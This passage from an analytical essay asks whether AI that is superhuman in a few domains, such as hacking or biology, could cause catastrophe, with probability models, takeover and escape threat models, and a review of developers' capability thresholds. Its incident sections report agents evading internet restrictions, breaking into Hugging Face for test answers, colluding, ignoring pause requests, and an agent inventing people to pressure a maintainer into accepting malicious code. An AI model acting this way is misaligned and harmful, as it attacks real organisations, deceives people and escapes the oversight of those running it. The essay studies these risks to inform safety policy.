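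Multiplying these effects by the number of voters would overstate AI's influence on an election, because the participants had agreed to talk with a chatbot and nobody was arguing the other side. In a real campaign, most people would ignore the chatbot, and the opposing party would have one too. Voters' existing beliefs, independent news and the ability to tell who is behind a message are also defenses. Rand's first experiment, in which the chatbot was correcting false beliefs, suggests that AI can strengthen those defenses too.

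The experiments are also poor evidence about whether AI is superhuman at persuasion. They compare a chatbot with advertisements or with no persuasion, rather than with the best politicians and con artists. And we can't tell from average effects on voters whether an AI could win the trust of one important person, such as a general or a data center administrator, over several months. This kind of manipulation may be more dangerous, and it is much harder to study ethically.

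An AI's skill at persuasion might matter even if it isn't superhuman. In The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Tom Davidson, who studies how small groups could use AI to seize power, describes three worrying capabilities. He sets the threshold at superhuman ability for cyberattacks and for military robots, but for persuasion and strategy the AI only has to match human leaders. This seems reasonable, because an AI can have millions of private conversations at once and a human leader can have only one.

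### Biology and other weapons-related science

This is the only domain on all six lists. Superiority in it could give a small group or an AI the power to destroy on a scale that now requires a state. Carlsmith adds that an AI might have advantages over people in such a conflict, because it can't catch a disease and its enemies may not know where to retaliate.

AI companies began to take the risk from biology seriously in 2025. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to produce weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent in July. Neither company said it had proof that its model could provide that much help. In December, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that models had overtaken PhD-level experts at troubleshooting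 laboratory experiments.

Those assessments are a year or more old, and AI has improved a great deal since. They also measure only advice, which is one part of what a weapons program needs. Carlsmith notes that some science requires laboratories, workers and physical experiments, and that the infrastructure can be large enough for others to notice. An AI that gives excellent advice is therefore most dangerous when used by people who already have equipment and some practical skill.

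How much extra skill in biology would be decisive depends on how quickly the world can detect an outbreak, develop a vaccine and distribute it. The same scientific ability can improve all three. This makes biology uncomfortable to restrict, because people will want to use an AI that can design vaccines. Carlsmith compares the situation to scientists breeding chimpanzees that are smarter than humans. If a new pandemic were raging and the chimps could quickly design a vaccine, it would be very hard to leave them locked in the laboratory.

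### Robots and the economy

An actor with superior drones and robots could use physical force without soldiers. Rulers have always needed people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. Machines that fight better than humans would remove this check, which is one reason they are on Davidson's list.

Skill at controlling robots, however, gives an AI little power without robots to control. In 2023, an AI pilot called Swift beat three champion drone racers on a course it had trained on, but this had no effect on the balance of power. Holding territory would require large numbers of machines, along with factories, fuel and spare parts, and the machines would have to contend with jamming and air defenses. Claude's rapid progress on a simulated robotics test is evidence only of skill at controlling robots. Carlsmith expects the need for physical equipment to become less of an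 obstacle as people automate more factories, vehicles and weapons, because an AI can control automated equipment more easily than equipment that needs human workers.

Economic productivity is a slower route to power and, at first, a peaceful one. Sotala, in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, describes companies replacing workers with AI because it is cheaper, then giving it more responsibility as it improves, until it runs large parts of society. The AI wouldn't need to escape or fight anyone. Qureshi describes a related worry, that if a human elite no longer needs other people's labor, strikes, elections and public pressure might continue but lose most of their force.

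The economy is the least suited of these domains to an AI with a few extreme strengths. Running most of an economy requires competence at a huge variety of jobs, and AI agents still do worse than professionals on much of the freelance work researchers have given them. But an uneven AI could make its owners rich in one market, and they could spend the money on whatever it lacks.

### Skills that make other skills usable

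Bostrom, Carlsmith and Arbital all include some form of strategy or planning. Unlike hacking or weapons design, planning gets its value from the other abilities and resources it puts to use, so a brilliant strategist with no money, followers or weapons can't do much.

Carlsmith therefore treats planning and awareness as conditions separate from advanced capability. An AI engages in *agentic planning* if it makes and carries out plans to achieve objectives, using a model of the world. It has *strategic awareness* if that model is good enough to represent the effects of gaining or losing power over people and the real world. The AI should be able to answer questions such as "what would happen if I had access to more computing power?" about as well as a human can, and it has to use the same knowledge when it plans.

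AlphaGo meets the first of these two conditions but not the second, because its model of the world contains only a Go board. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request may fail the first, since writing a plan for someone else is different from acting on one. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches strategic awareness to the narrower idea of situational awareness, meaning that an AI knows it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use.

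Arbital describes what it takes to combine domains. A bee can build a hive and a beaver can build a dam, but neither can look at the other's work and design a stronger dam with a honeycomb structure. An AI trying to escape its computer by imitating a cellphone signal would have to understand memory chips, phones, the internet and the people who might notice, as well as how each of these affects the others.

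If such a plan has several stages, the weakest one can matter most. Suppose there are four independent stages, and the AI has a 90% chance of success at three of them and a 20% chance at the fourth. The plan then works about 15% of the time. Perfecting one of the strong stages raises this only to 16%, but raising the weak stage to 60% brings it to 44%. An evaluator who tracks only the AI's strongest capabilities would miss an improvement in the weak stage.

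The same reasoning applies to persuasion. TakeOverBench's *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation* describes a takeover in which the AI needs long-term planning as well as skill with people. A chatbot that could win any single argument but couldn't remember earlier conversations would have trouble running a conspiracy.

Current models probably have most of the knowledge that strategic awareness requires. They can explain why more computing power would help an AI, and AI agents routinely make and carry out plans. They are less reliable on long projects that depend on judgment, but this weakness matters mainly when an AI acts alone. A government or criminal group using the AI could set the objective and keep the project going.

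### Why superhuman mathematics is not enough

A quick way to judge a domain is to ask how much power the best human in it has because of that skill. The best hackers can shut down a hospital or steal from a bank. The world chess champion has fame and prize money, and the best living mathematician has less of both. The test is imperfect because an AI far beyond the human range might be able to use a skill in ways no person could. It is hard to think of such uses for chess, since the moves affect only the game, however good they are.

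Skill at chess is also weak evidence of skill elsewhere. *The bullseye framework*, an essay skeptical of AI catastrophe, argues that training removes the flaws that hurt an AI in its own domain and leaves the others. Bobby Fischer's conspiracy theories, for example, didn't make him worse at chess. It concludes that "idiot savant" AIs are likely, and that an AI would be especially flawed at things its developers never meant it to do, such as conquering the planet. One reader replied that developers might well train an AI in many of the skills that conquest requires, including strategic planning and getting people to do what it wants.

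Mathematics is more relevant to the rest of the world than chess is, and some people expected skill at it to indicate much more general ability. Bensinger quotes an early 2021 comment by Nate Soares, also of MIRI, that good theorem proving and good programming would be "a hair's breadth away from full AGI already". AI now does both very well. It is too early to tell whether Soares was right, but the systems that prove famous theorems still have serious weaknesses, which suggests that the remaining gap is larger than he expected.

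A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would give whoever had it little power. It would not itself break the encryption used on the internet, though both involve prime numbers, because code-breakers can already write a program that assumes the hypothesis is true and see whether it works. A much faster way to factor numbers would break RSA, and an AI that found one and kept it secret would have a major advantage until everyone changed their encryption.

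Mathematics could also matter through AI research. Christiano told his Toronto audience that AI had produced a surge of mathematical results in October 2026 that surpassed those of the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. According to BetaKit, he considers the two fields very similar, though machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power. Machine learning also receives much more attention and investment.

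The third connection is through training. Much of hacking is as easy to check automatically as a proof, since an attack on a test system either succeeds or fails. Persuasion and biology are harder to train with automatic checks. So when an AI suddenly becomes superhuman at mathematics, hacking is the first decisive domain to evaluate, even if nobody intended to train the AI to hack.

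## Testing whether partial superiority is enough for catastrophe

An AI that is far better than people at hacking or biology, and worse than they are at much else, clearly has some power. Whether it has enough to cause a catastrophe depends on the catastrophe, and people use the word for at least three different outcomes:

- *Domination*: AI systems control what happens on Earth, as humans do now. Christiano says that trying to stop them would then be as futile as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military.
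- *Mass harm*: an attack or accident kills millions of people, whether or not anyone is in control afterward.
- *Gradual loss of control*: people hand one decision after another to AI systems until they can no longer take them back. No attack is necessary.

Arguments about partial superiority usually concern domination or mass harm.

### The two arguments

The case that partial superiority is enough draws on Sotala's crucial capabilities and Carlsmith's condition of advanced capability. It can be set out like this:

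1. Superhuman ability in any of a few domains, such as hacking or weapons science, gives great power to whoever can use it.
2. An AI can have that ability in one of these domains while remaining weak in others.
3. There are several routes to catastrophe, and each needs only a few abilities.
4. On at least one route, the AI's other abilities are good enough, or someone else can supply the missing ones.
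5. Therefore, an AI could make a catastrophe possible without being superhuman, or even competent, at most things.

The case that it is not enough runs as follows:

1. Superhuman ability in a dangerous domain does great harm only as part of a larger plan.
2. Every plan that leads to catastrophe needs many abilities at once, such as planning over months, avoiding detection, handling people and acting in the physical world.
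3. An uneven AI lacks at least one of these abilities.
4. Nothing else can reliably supply it.
5. Therefore, an uneven AI can't cause a catastrophe until it has overcome its weaknesses.

Two people could agree on every score in an AI's capability profile and still disagree about whether partial superiority is enough for catastrophe, because one thinks catastrophe requires many skills at once and the other thinks any one of several would do. A single missing skill would prevent catastrophe if every plan required every skill, but if there are several routes that each require only a few, it blocks only the routes that depend on it. The two sides also disagree about whether an AI can substitute something else for what it lacks, but that matters only if the plan requires the missing thing.

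### Conjunctive and disjunctive models

In a conjunctive model of risk, disaster requires several conditions to all hold, so it can't be more likely than the least likely condition. EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives the example of Carlsmith's model of power-seeking AI, which has six necessary conditions. Its example of a disjunctive model is Nate Soares's, in which any one of several conditions is enough, so disaster is at least as likely as the most likely condition.

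Whether a catastrophe requires all of several conditions or just one of them can matter more than the probability assigned to each. If it requires six independent conditions, each with an 80% chance, its probability is only 26%. If any one of the six is enough, its probability is 47% even when each has only a 10% chance. People who list the steps that must go right for an AI will therefore tend to be less alarmed than people who list the ways things could go wrong for humans.

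Most of the conditions in Carlsmith's model concern whether people will build and use such systems and whether the systems will seek power, so the model is not an argument that an AI needs many skills. A model can require all of these conditions to hold and still treat any one of several skills as enough.

Real cases combine the two structures. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are four routes to catastrophe, each requiring three skills, and that the AI has a 50% chance of having any given skill. A route is open if the AI has all three skills, even if nobody will try it or it would fail.

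| Assumption | Calculation | Chance that at least one route is open |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve skills are different and independent | 1 − (1 − 0.5³)⁴ | 41% |
| All four routes share one skill | 0.5 × [1 − (1 − 0.5²)⁴] | 34% |
| They share one skill, and the AI has only a 10% chance of having it | 0.1 × [1 − (1 − 0.5²)⁴] | 7% |

In general, if the AI has the shared skill with probability $s$ and each of the other skills with probability $q$, and there are $n$ routes with two other skills each, the chance is

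$$P = s\left[1-(1-q^2)^n\right]$$

The part in brackets can't exceed 1, so $P$ can't exceed $s$, however many routes there are. In the last row of the table, doubling the number of routes to eight would raise $P$ only from 7% to 9%, while doubling the AI's chance of having the shared skill would raise it to 14%. Whether the AI has the shared skill therefore matters more than the number of routes, and a long list of frightening scenarios is weak evidence of danger if they all depend on something the AI can't do.

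The skills may not be independent, either. If the AI had a 50% chance of having all the skills and otherwise had none, the first row would be 50% instead of 41%. People's abilities tend to be correlated in this way. An uneven AI's skills are somewhere between independent and fully correlated, but nobody has measured where.

Routes to catastrophe plausibly all require long-term planning, staying undetected and good judgment when a plan goes wrong. Current models are unreliable at some of these skills, which is reassuring until AI research or ordinary progress closes the gap. But nobody reliably knows what catastrophe requires. An evaluator could be reassured by a low score on a skill that everyone assumed was essential, and then discover a route that doesn't use it.

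### People as the missing part

A missing skill also doesn't block the AI if someone else can supply it. In the 7% case, suppose an outsider has an even chance of supplying the shared skill when the AI lacks it. The chance that the skill is available rises from 10% to 55%, and the chance that some route is open rises to 38%, higher than in the row where the AI had a 50% chance of having the skill itself.

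The most obvious outsider is a person, as Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, pointed out in February 2026 when launching the International AI Safety Report. According to Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026), he called the idea of AGI reaching human levels meaningless because we will have systems that are "extremely stupid and weak in some ways and dangerous in the wrong hands".

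The hands in that remark matter because a person who directs an AI can choose the target, raise the money, keep the project secret and decide what to do when something fails. The AI then doesn't need its own goals or an understanding of power, so it could fail Carlsmith's conditions on planning and strategic awareness and still be the most important part of an attack. The spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 worked roughly this way, with people choosing the targets and Claude doing most of the hacking.

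People can fill in for abilities an AI lacks, but only imperfectly. Very few people want to kill millions, and accomplices talk, change their minds and get caught. If each of ten accomplices has an independent 10% chance of giving a plot away, there is a 65% chance that at least one will. A person can't keep up with an AI that has to react in milliseconds. And someone who knows little biology can't tell when an AI's biology advice is wrong, so an unreliable AI is most useful to experts, who need its help least.

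An AI acting on its own would also have a much harder time getting human help, because it would have to hire, persuade or deceive people, and it may be bad at that. Human help is therefore stronger support for the claim that uneven AI is dangerous when misused than for the claim that it could take over by itself.

### Other AIs as the missing part

Other AIs might also make up for an AI's weakness. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argued that general intelligence could come from a large collection of AI services instead of a single mind. Each service performs a task, such as translation or engineering design, and one develops new services. Together they could perform nearly every task at a superintelligent level, even if no single system did.

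If Drexler is right, testing one model at a time could badly understate what its owner can do. A company could combine a model that is superhuman at hacking with another that plans well and a third that reads images reliably. The combination could be as good in each domain as the best of the three models in that domain.

Drexler meant much of this as reassurance. In his model, people can get the benefits of superintelligence without building a powerful agent with broad goals, and they can guide development without slowing it much. But he also warns that AI services could empower bad actors and make dangerous agents easier to build. Daniel Kokotajlo and his AI Futures Project colleague Thomas Larsen are less reassured by such collections. They think many narrow AIs could act together as one superintelligence.

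Combining specialist systems requires something to divide the work, pass results from one system to the next and notice when a result is wrong. Doing this is itself a skill, close to the judgment that current models lack.

Different models also tend to share weaknesses, because companies train them in similar ways. If three models each have an independent 10% chance of having a particular skill, the chance that at least one has it is about 27%. If the same factor determines whether all three have it, the chance stays at 10%, and adding more models with that shared factor doesn't raise it.

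The systems face a further difficulty only if they are acting against the wishes of the people who run them, because they then have to cooperate without permission. Drexler argued that collusion among AI systems is fragile and easy to disrupt, which was a reasonable guess in 2019. In 2026 this was tested by accident on a large scale, at least for copies of similar models, and many of the agents colluded.

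### Numbers and speed

An AI can run as thousands of copies, each working faster than a person, which can make up for unreliability. If each attempt at a task has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. But if the AI completely lacks a skill the task requires, each attempt has zero chance of success, and more attempts don't help.

Failures can also warn the defenders. Let $a$ be the chance that an attempt succeeds and $d$ the chance that it fails in a way that makes the defenders shut everything down. Otherwise the AI tries again. The chance that it eventually succeeds is then

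$$\frac{a}{a+d}$$

With $a$ at 1% and $d$ at 5%, this is only 17%, no matter how many copies there are. If $d$ is 0.1%, it is 91%. Running many copies is therefore a good substitute for skill when failures go unnoticed, as when an AI searches its own copy of a program for flaws, but a poor one when each failure is easy to notice, as in recruiting conspirators.

Speed has similar limits. It helps with work done entirely on a computer, but much less with laboratory work or building factories. It also doesn't correct bad judgment, so a faster system may only make the same mistakes sooner.

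### The Hugging Face breach

Two incidents in July 2026 provide some evidence on whether weaknesses stop capable agents. Both happened during hacking tests, under looser restrictions than those on public models.

OpenAI was testing several models as agents, including a powerful one used only for internal research, and had tried to keep them off the internet. The agents got around this restriction and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to look for answers to the test. No person had told them to do this. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI later described the breach as "the first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization".

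The agents can fairly be called a "collective" because they turned an internal software service into a message board, though they were supposed to work separately. METR's review found that roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

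OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents divided up their work. Some looked for security flaws, others for passwords and similar credentials, and others coordinated. They continued one another's work and offered their expertise in exchange for help. OpenAI concluded that pooling their work let them do far more than any agent might have done alone. Much of this cooperation began with agents that were stuck. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Other AIs and sheer numbers made up for what individual agents lacked, without anyone designing the arrangement.

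The agents also made mistakes that would embarrass a human team. Some ignored requests to pause and blocked other agents' work. Most already had the answers they needed, but they had read about the test online and believed the grader would also check how they had found those answers. They kept attacking a real company for days, which did not improve their scores because OpenAI's version of the grader did not check their methods.

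One agent stopped because it recognized that attacking Hugging Face's real systems would be unauthorized. Another agent then posted a message telling it to go ahead within six minutes. The first agent treated this as permission and continued.

None of these weaknesses prevented the breach, in which the agents ran their own code on dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Poor coordination presumably slowed them down, but their poor judgment about the grader kept the attack going, and agents that better understood their authority would not have resumed after stopping. Weaknesses protect us only when they impair something an attack needs, and some instead impair what would make an agent hold back, which makes it more dangerous.

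OpenAI's public products might not have done the same. OpenAI found that the standard ChatGPT setup and instructions could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold. It also found that its system for monitoring models' written reasoning, which it had not applied to this test, would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach. Some agents read the message board, decided that the activity was wrong and left without joining in.

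### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The second incident came later the same month. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the test and took unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of the 10 runs and took part in 43 runs overall, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

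In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. A person had to approve the change, so the agent invented several people and used them to pressure a maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence that the agents had caused any real harm.

This case fits the conjunctive view much better than the Hugging Face breach. The plan needed two skills, writing the code and persuading a person to accept it, and the plan failed at the persuasion step. The agent's unusual network traffic also set off AISI's security alert, and staff shut down all the runs within about an hour.

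AISI was not very reassured, saying that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance rather than any technical barrier. Even if maintainers refused 99% of such requests, an AI could send them to a hundred projects and, on average, have one accepted.

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. A mistake in the instructions also led some agents to believe that they couldn't solve the challenge by legitimate means. The mistake doesn't explain every case, because in some runs an agent behaved this way even though it had been given what it needed.

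*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that, in later simulations, Mythos 5 often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said the attack would harm real people. The model often had the relevant knowledge but did not act on it, so a test that asked it whether the attack was harmful would have given it a good score for judgment.

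Skill alone also didn't determine which models attacked. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the incident from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. Even when a capability profile shows that a model could carry out an attack, it can't show how likely the model is to try.

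### Does unevenness keep an AI dependent?

Morris and colleagues make the best case for reassurance. They argue that a very uneven AI would depend on people to make up for its weaknesses, and that those people would probably also supervise it more closely.

The July incidents partly support them. AISI's agent needed a human's approval and didn't get it. But an AI can also depend on people who don't supervise it, such as a criminal or an employee who approves whatever it produces. In OpenAI's case, the agents relied on one another. A team noticed some of their messages in late May but did not explain their significance to the people who later handled the security response.

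Morris and colleagues also describe a danger of uneven capability that they call the "Golem Problem", after the clay servant of Jewish legend. A system could be superhuman in a narrow domain but lack the common sense to operate safely, so that it pursues a narrow objective without anticipating the consequences. Agents that break into a company to get a better test score are a good example. Unevenness may therefore make a deliberate takeover less likely and a serious accident more likely, though nobody has measured either effect.

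### The gap between capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argued in a 2025 essay that AI is a normal technology, raise a broader objection. They distinguish a system's capability, or what it can do, from its power to change the world. An AI gains power only as far as people connect it to things that matter, which institutions usually do slowly. People can also restrict its access, require approval for important actions and keep records of what it does. On this view, the aim should be to keep AI systems from gaining too much power, which may be possible even if we can't limit their intelligence.

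This explains a good deal, including why superhuman mathematics has not made any AI powerful. It explains hacking less well, because hacking consists largely of getting access that nobody has granted. At Hugging Face, agents used their capability to gain a small amount of power within days, without waiting for any institution to adopt them.

It was still a small amount. Running code on a company's servers is very far from controlling a country, and the agents soon lost their access. The hundredfold reduction from OpenAI's standard setup also suggests that ordinary controls of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor favor can work well. But the breach undermines the assumption that a leading AI company will apply those controls everywhere, including to its own experiments.

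### Defenders with AI

Defenders also have capable AI. The Citizen's *Rogue AI models exploited zero-day flaw to hack Hugging Face, OpenAI reveals* reports that Hugging Face's security staff and AI agents detected and stopped the intrusion. They had already begun to reconstruct what happened, using open-source models, before Hugging Face and OpenAI made contact. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, concluded that every defender should have broad access to AI.

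As Carlsmith expected, AI hackers are facing defenses that AI has also improved. A model that would have been unstoppable two years earlier could have no advantage over those defenses.

The International AI Safety Report, which Rediff quotes, considers it uncertain whether attackers or defenders will benefit more. It cites a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, a skill that both can use. Defenders are also at a disadvantage because an attacker needs only one route to succeed. If they have a 90% chance of blocking each of four independent routes, they have only a 66% chance of blocking all four. And OpenAI had not released the strongest of its models involved in this incident, so an outside defender could not have been using it.

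AI defenders are also likely to help more against hacking than against a pathogen. A security team can install a fix in hours if it has to, but a vaccine has to go through factories and clinics.

### Mass harm, domination and gradual loss of control

Partial superiority is most likely to be enough for mass harm, because the attacker has to succeed only once and nothing has to keep working afterward. A person can supply the motive and the planning. If a capable group used an AI with superhuman ability in biology against weak defenses, the attack could plausibly kill millions, even if the AI couldn't operate on its own for a day. The main obstacles are the need for equipment and practical skill, and the small number of groups that want such an outcome.

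Domination is much harder because an AI trying to rule has to defeat its opponents, keep them from recovering, and maintain the chips, power stations and supply chains it runs on. If its control had a 90% chance of surviving each year, it would have only a 35% chance of lasting ten years. Almost any serious weakness in planning, persuasion or physical work would matter at some point, so the opposing argument's premise that a plan needs many abilities at once is close to true here. An uneven AI would need substitutes for most of the abilities it lacked and would have to keep those substitutes cooperating.

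Christiano argues that the Hugging Face breach followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. The main differences were that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and did not aim to take over completely. The similarity is a good reason to take their conduct seriously. But both differences concern what the agents were trying to do, and the breach provides little evidence about whether they had the skills to hold on to power against a government trying to remove them. If people direct the AI, those people could come to dominate everyone else, which would require less of the AI but have the same consequences for those dominated.

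Gradual loss of control depends on broad capability, as in Sotala's scenario of companies replacing their workers, and hardly at all on exceptional ability in hacking or biology. Morris and colleagues suggest that very uneven systems are more likely to complement human workers, while a more even system might have little effect on employment until it became cheaper than people, and then replace them rapidly. If so, unevenness would slow the loss of control.

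Uneven capability might not keep people in charge. If a person's job is to correct an AI's occasional mistakes, the AI may be making most of the decisions. Drexler argued that competition gives people little incentive to hand over strategic decisions, as opposed to routine ones. That is plausible for a government deciding whether to go to war, but less so for a company whose rivals let AI set prices, hire staff and choose investments within seconds. An AI that is bad at some of these tasks could still take over the others one at a time. Its failures would give people a reason to take decisions back only if they noticed the failures and still knew how to do the work.

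## Setting thresholds for action when capability is uneven

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer or government has committed to act, for instance by adding safeguards or delaying a release. They can set either a separate threshold for each dangerous domain, such as hacking, or a single threshold for general capability. The choice would matter less if AI systems had human-like ability profiles, because a system that scored high in one domain would usually score high in the others. But an uneven system can cross one kind of threshold without crossing the other.

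### A domain threshold and a general one

Take the invented AI from the section on general levels, which ranks at the 100th percentile of skilled adults in mathematics, the 99th in coding, the 90th in writing, the 40th in visual perception and the 10th in long-term memory. Suppose one company acts when an AI reaches the 95th percentile in coding, which it treats as a warning sign for hacking. Another company acts when the average across all five domains reaches 80. A second invented AI, at the 85th percentile in everything, makes the contrast clearer:

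| | Uneven AI | Even AI |
|---|---|---|
| Coding score | 99 | 85 |
| Average score | 67.8 | 85 |
| Coding threshold of 95 | Act | Don't act |
| General threshold of 80 | Don't act | Act |

Each company misses a system it should worry about. The company with the general threshold misses one that might already be very useful to hackers, because the system's poor memory and vision lower its average. The company with the coding threshold misses one that could work on its own for months without any obvious weakness.

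Lowering the general threshold to 65 would catch the uneven AI, but it would also catch an AI that was slightly above average at everything, which would not be an emergency. Adding more domain thresholds helps only with dangers people have already thought of.

One compromise is to use a general measure to decide which models need domain-specific tests. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defended this in 2024, with training compute as the measure. Regulators would require tests for biological and hacking risks only above a certain amount of compute, which would spare small companies the expense. The argument relied on the most capable models also taking the most compute to train.

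That assumption was already doubtful when *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that companies were turning to other ways of improving models, such as letting them reason for longer. It looks even more doubtful now. A 2023 White House order set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, but most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than that to train, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026).

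### Tripwire capabilities

AI companies began publishing domain thresholds in late 2023, as part of what Holden Karnofsky calls if-then commitments. If a model has a certain capability, the company must have certain safeguards in place or delay the model. None of the early frameworks explained how the company had chosen its thresholds. Karnofsky (2024) tried to supply the missing reasoning in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*.

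A tripwire capability is one that could pose a serious catastrophic risk and would therefore justify strong, possibly burdensome safeguards. Karnofsky wanted each tripwire to have a plausible account of how it would cause harm and to be likely enough that it might emerge fairly soon. The safeguards also had to be difficult to adopt, because a company can adopt easy ones as soon as it suspects a risk.

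The potential damage had to be very high: a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. Behind this is a comparison of costs and benefits. If safeguards cost $C$ and would prevent damage of $D$, they are worth having when the chance $p$ of that damage satisfies

$$p > \frac{C}{D}$$

If safeguards cost $2 billion, a 2% chance of the larger loss would justify them, as would a 20% chance of the smaller one. Karnofsky doesn't give percentages, and nobody can estimate them well for capabilities that don't exist yet. The potential damage also has to stay high after people have reacted. AI-assisted fraud might not meet this condition, because banks would improve their defenses after the first incidents.

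Karnofsky ended up with six tripwires:

- advising a nonexpert on making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction
- helping a moderately resourced state program to deploy far more damaging weapons of this kind
- making professional persuasion dramatically more cost-effective
- greatly improving the hacking operations of a moderately resourced state
- dramatically speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new software flaws
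- automating AI research or dramatically accelerating it

Most of these don't require a superhuman AI. Karnofsky mainly asked what could go wrong if people could copy an AI with a human expert's skills and run it at scale.

He also proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests of a capability that anyone could run in practice. In one, the AI would guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making a biological weapon. Such a test is slow and expensive, so a company would normally use cheaper tests of abilities that the full task requires. A model that failed these tests would presumably fail the limit eval too.

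An uneven system may fail an easy task and succeed at a harder one, so a failed test is reassuring only if the dangerous task depends on the ability tested and no person or tool could supply that ability.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a more direct approach. Researchers ask novices to simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model and some without, and measure how much the model raises their success rate. The novices can make up for the model's weaknesses, as real attackers would.

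### The companies' frameworks

The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind still focus mainly on unusually high capability in dangerous domains, as Morris and colleagues observed in January 2026. The versions summarized here are OpenAI's from April 2025, Google DeepMind's from September 2025 and Anthropic's from 2026.

| Company | Domains include | AI research threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
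| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI self-improvement | *High*: like giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. *Critical*: fully automated AI research | *High*: safeguards before release. *Critical*: safeguards during development too |
| Google DeepMind | Weapons of mass destruction, hacking, harmful manipulation, AI research | Substantially accelerating AI progress, or fully automating any research team's work at similar cost | Protection against theft of the model, and safeguards before release |
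| Anthropic | Weapons of mass destruction, AI research | Replacing all its researchers at competitive cost, or doubling the pace of AI progress | Risk reports, closer monitoring and security work |

The companies disagree most about persuasion. OpenAI removed it from its list of tracked domains in 2025, and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation a few months later.

All three include AI research because, although it harms nobody directly, it could quickly change an AI's other capabilities. All three also have at least one threshold short of fully replacing human researchers. This matters for uneven systems, which could speed up research enormously without being able to replace the researchers.

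Anthropic's thresholds now bind it less than they used to. In February 2026 it dropped a promise to delay dangerous models and said it would not stop developing one if a competitor had already released something comparable or better, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the industry. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls it a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. If that is right, Anthropic's thresholds are closer to warning levels than to strict thresholds.

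### Anthropic meets its research threshold

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold for AI research. It had done so by the second route, which is based on the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) lists three conditions for this route. Anthropic must observe or expect as much progress in one year as it would normally see in two, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

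Anthropic based the decision on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had concluded that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. The decision is compatible with that conclusion, which was about only one model.

The earlier history shows that it is hard to apply a precise threshold to an imprecise measurement. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that leading indicators pointed to a speedup of less than 2. METR calculated from the report's private version that the company's own figures implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but said the models had plausibly crossed the threshold already. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that they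 had not. Even METR's later estimate for October was too uncertain to settle which side of the threshold Anthropic was on.

A decision based on expectations at least avoids waiting for benchmark scores, which rise only after the faster research has happened, but outsiders can't check such a decision. Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models from METR's assessment, and the filing doesn't identify the models or give the expected amount of acceleration.

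Meeting the threshold didn't trigger a pause. Anthropic said it was evaluating the implications and would publish more. Faisal reports that later that month, the company delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks because of concerns about AI improving itself.

### OpenAI's proposal for a shared number

OpenAI wants companies to agree on limits based largely on one general measure, how smart AI is relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that these limits evolve and that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive threshold. They suggested that the criteria for passing the first threshold focus on whether people can still monitor what models are doing.

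Their preferred measure is perplexity, which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed eight days earlier. It describes how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and the passage has $N$ tokens, then

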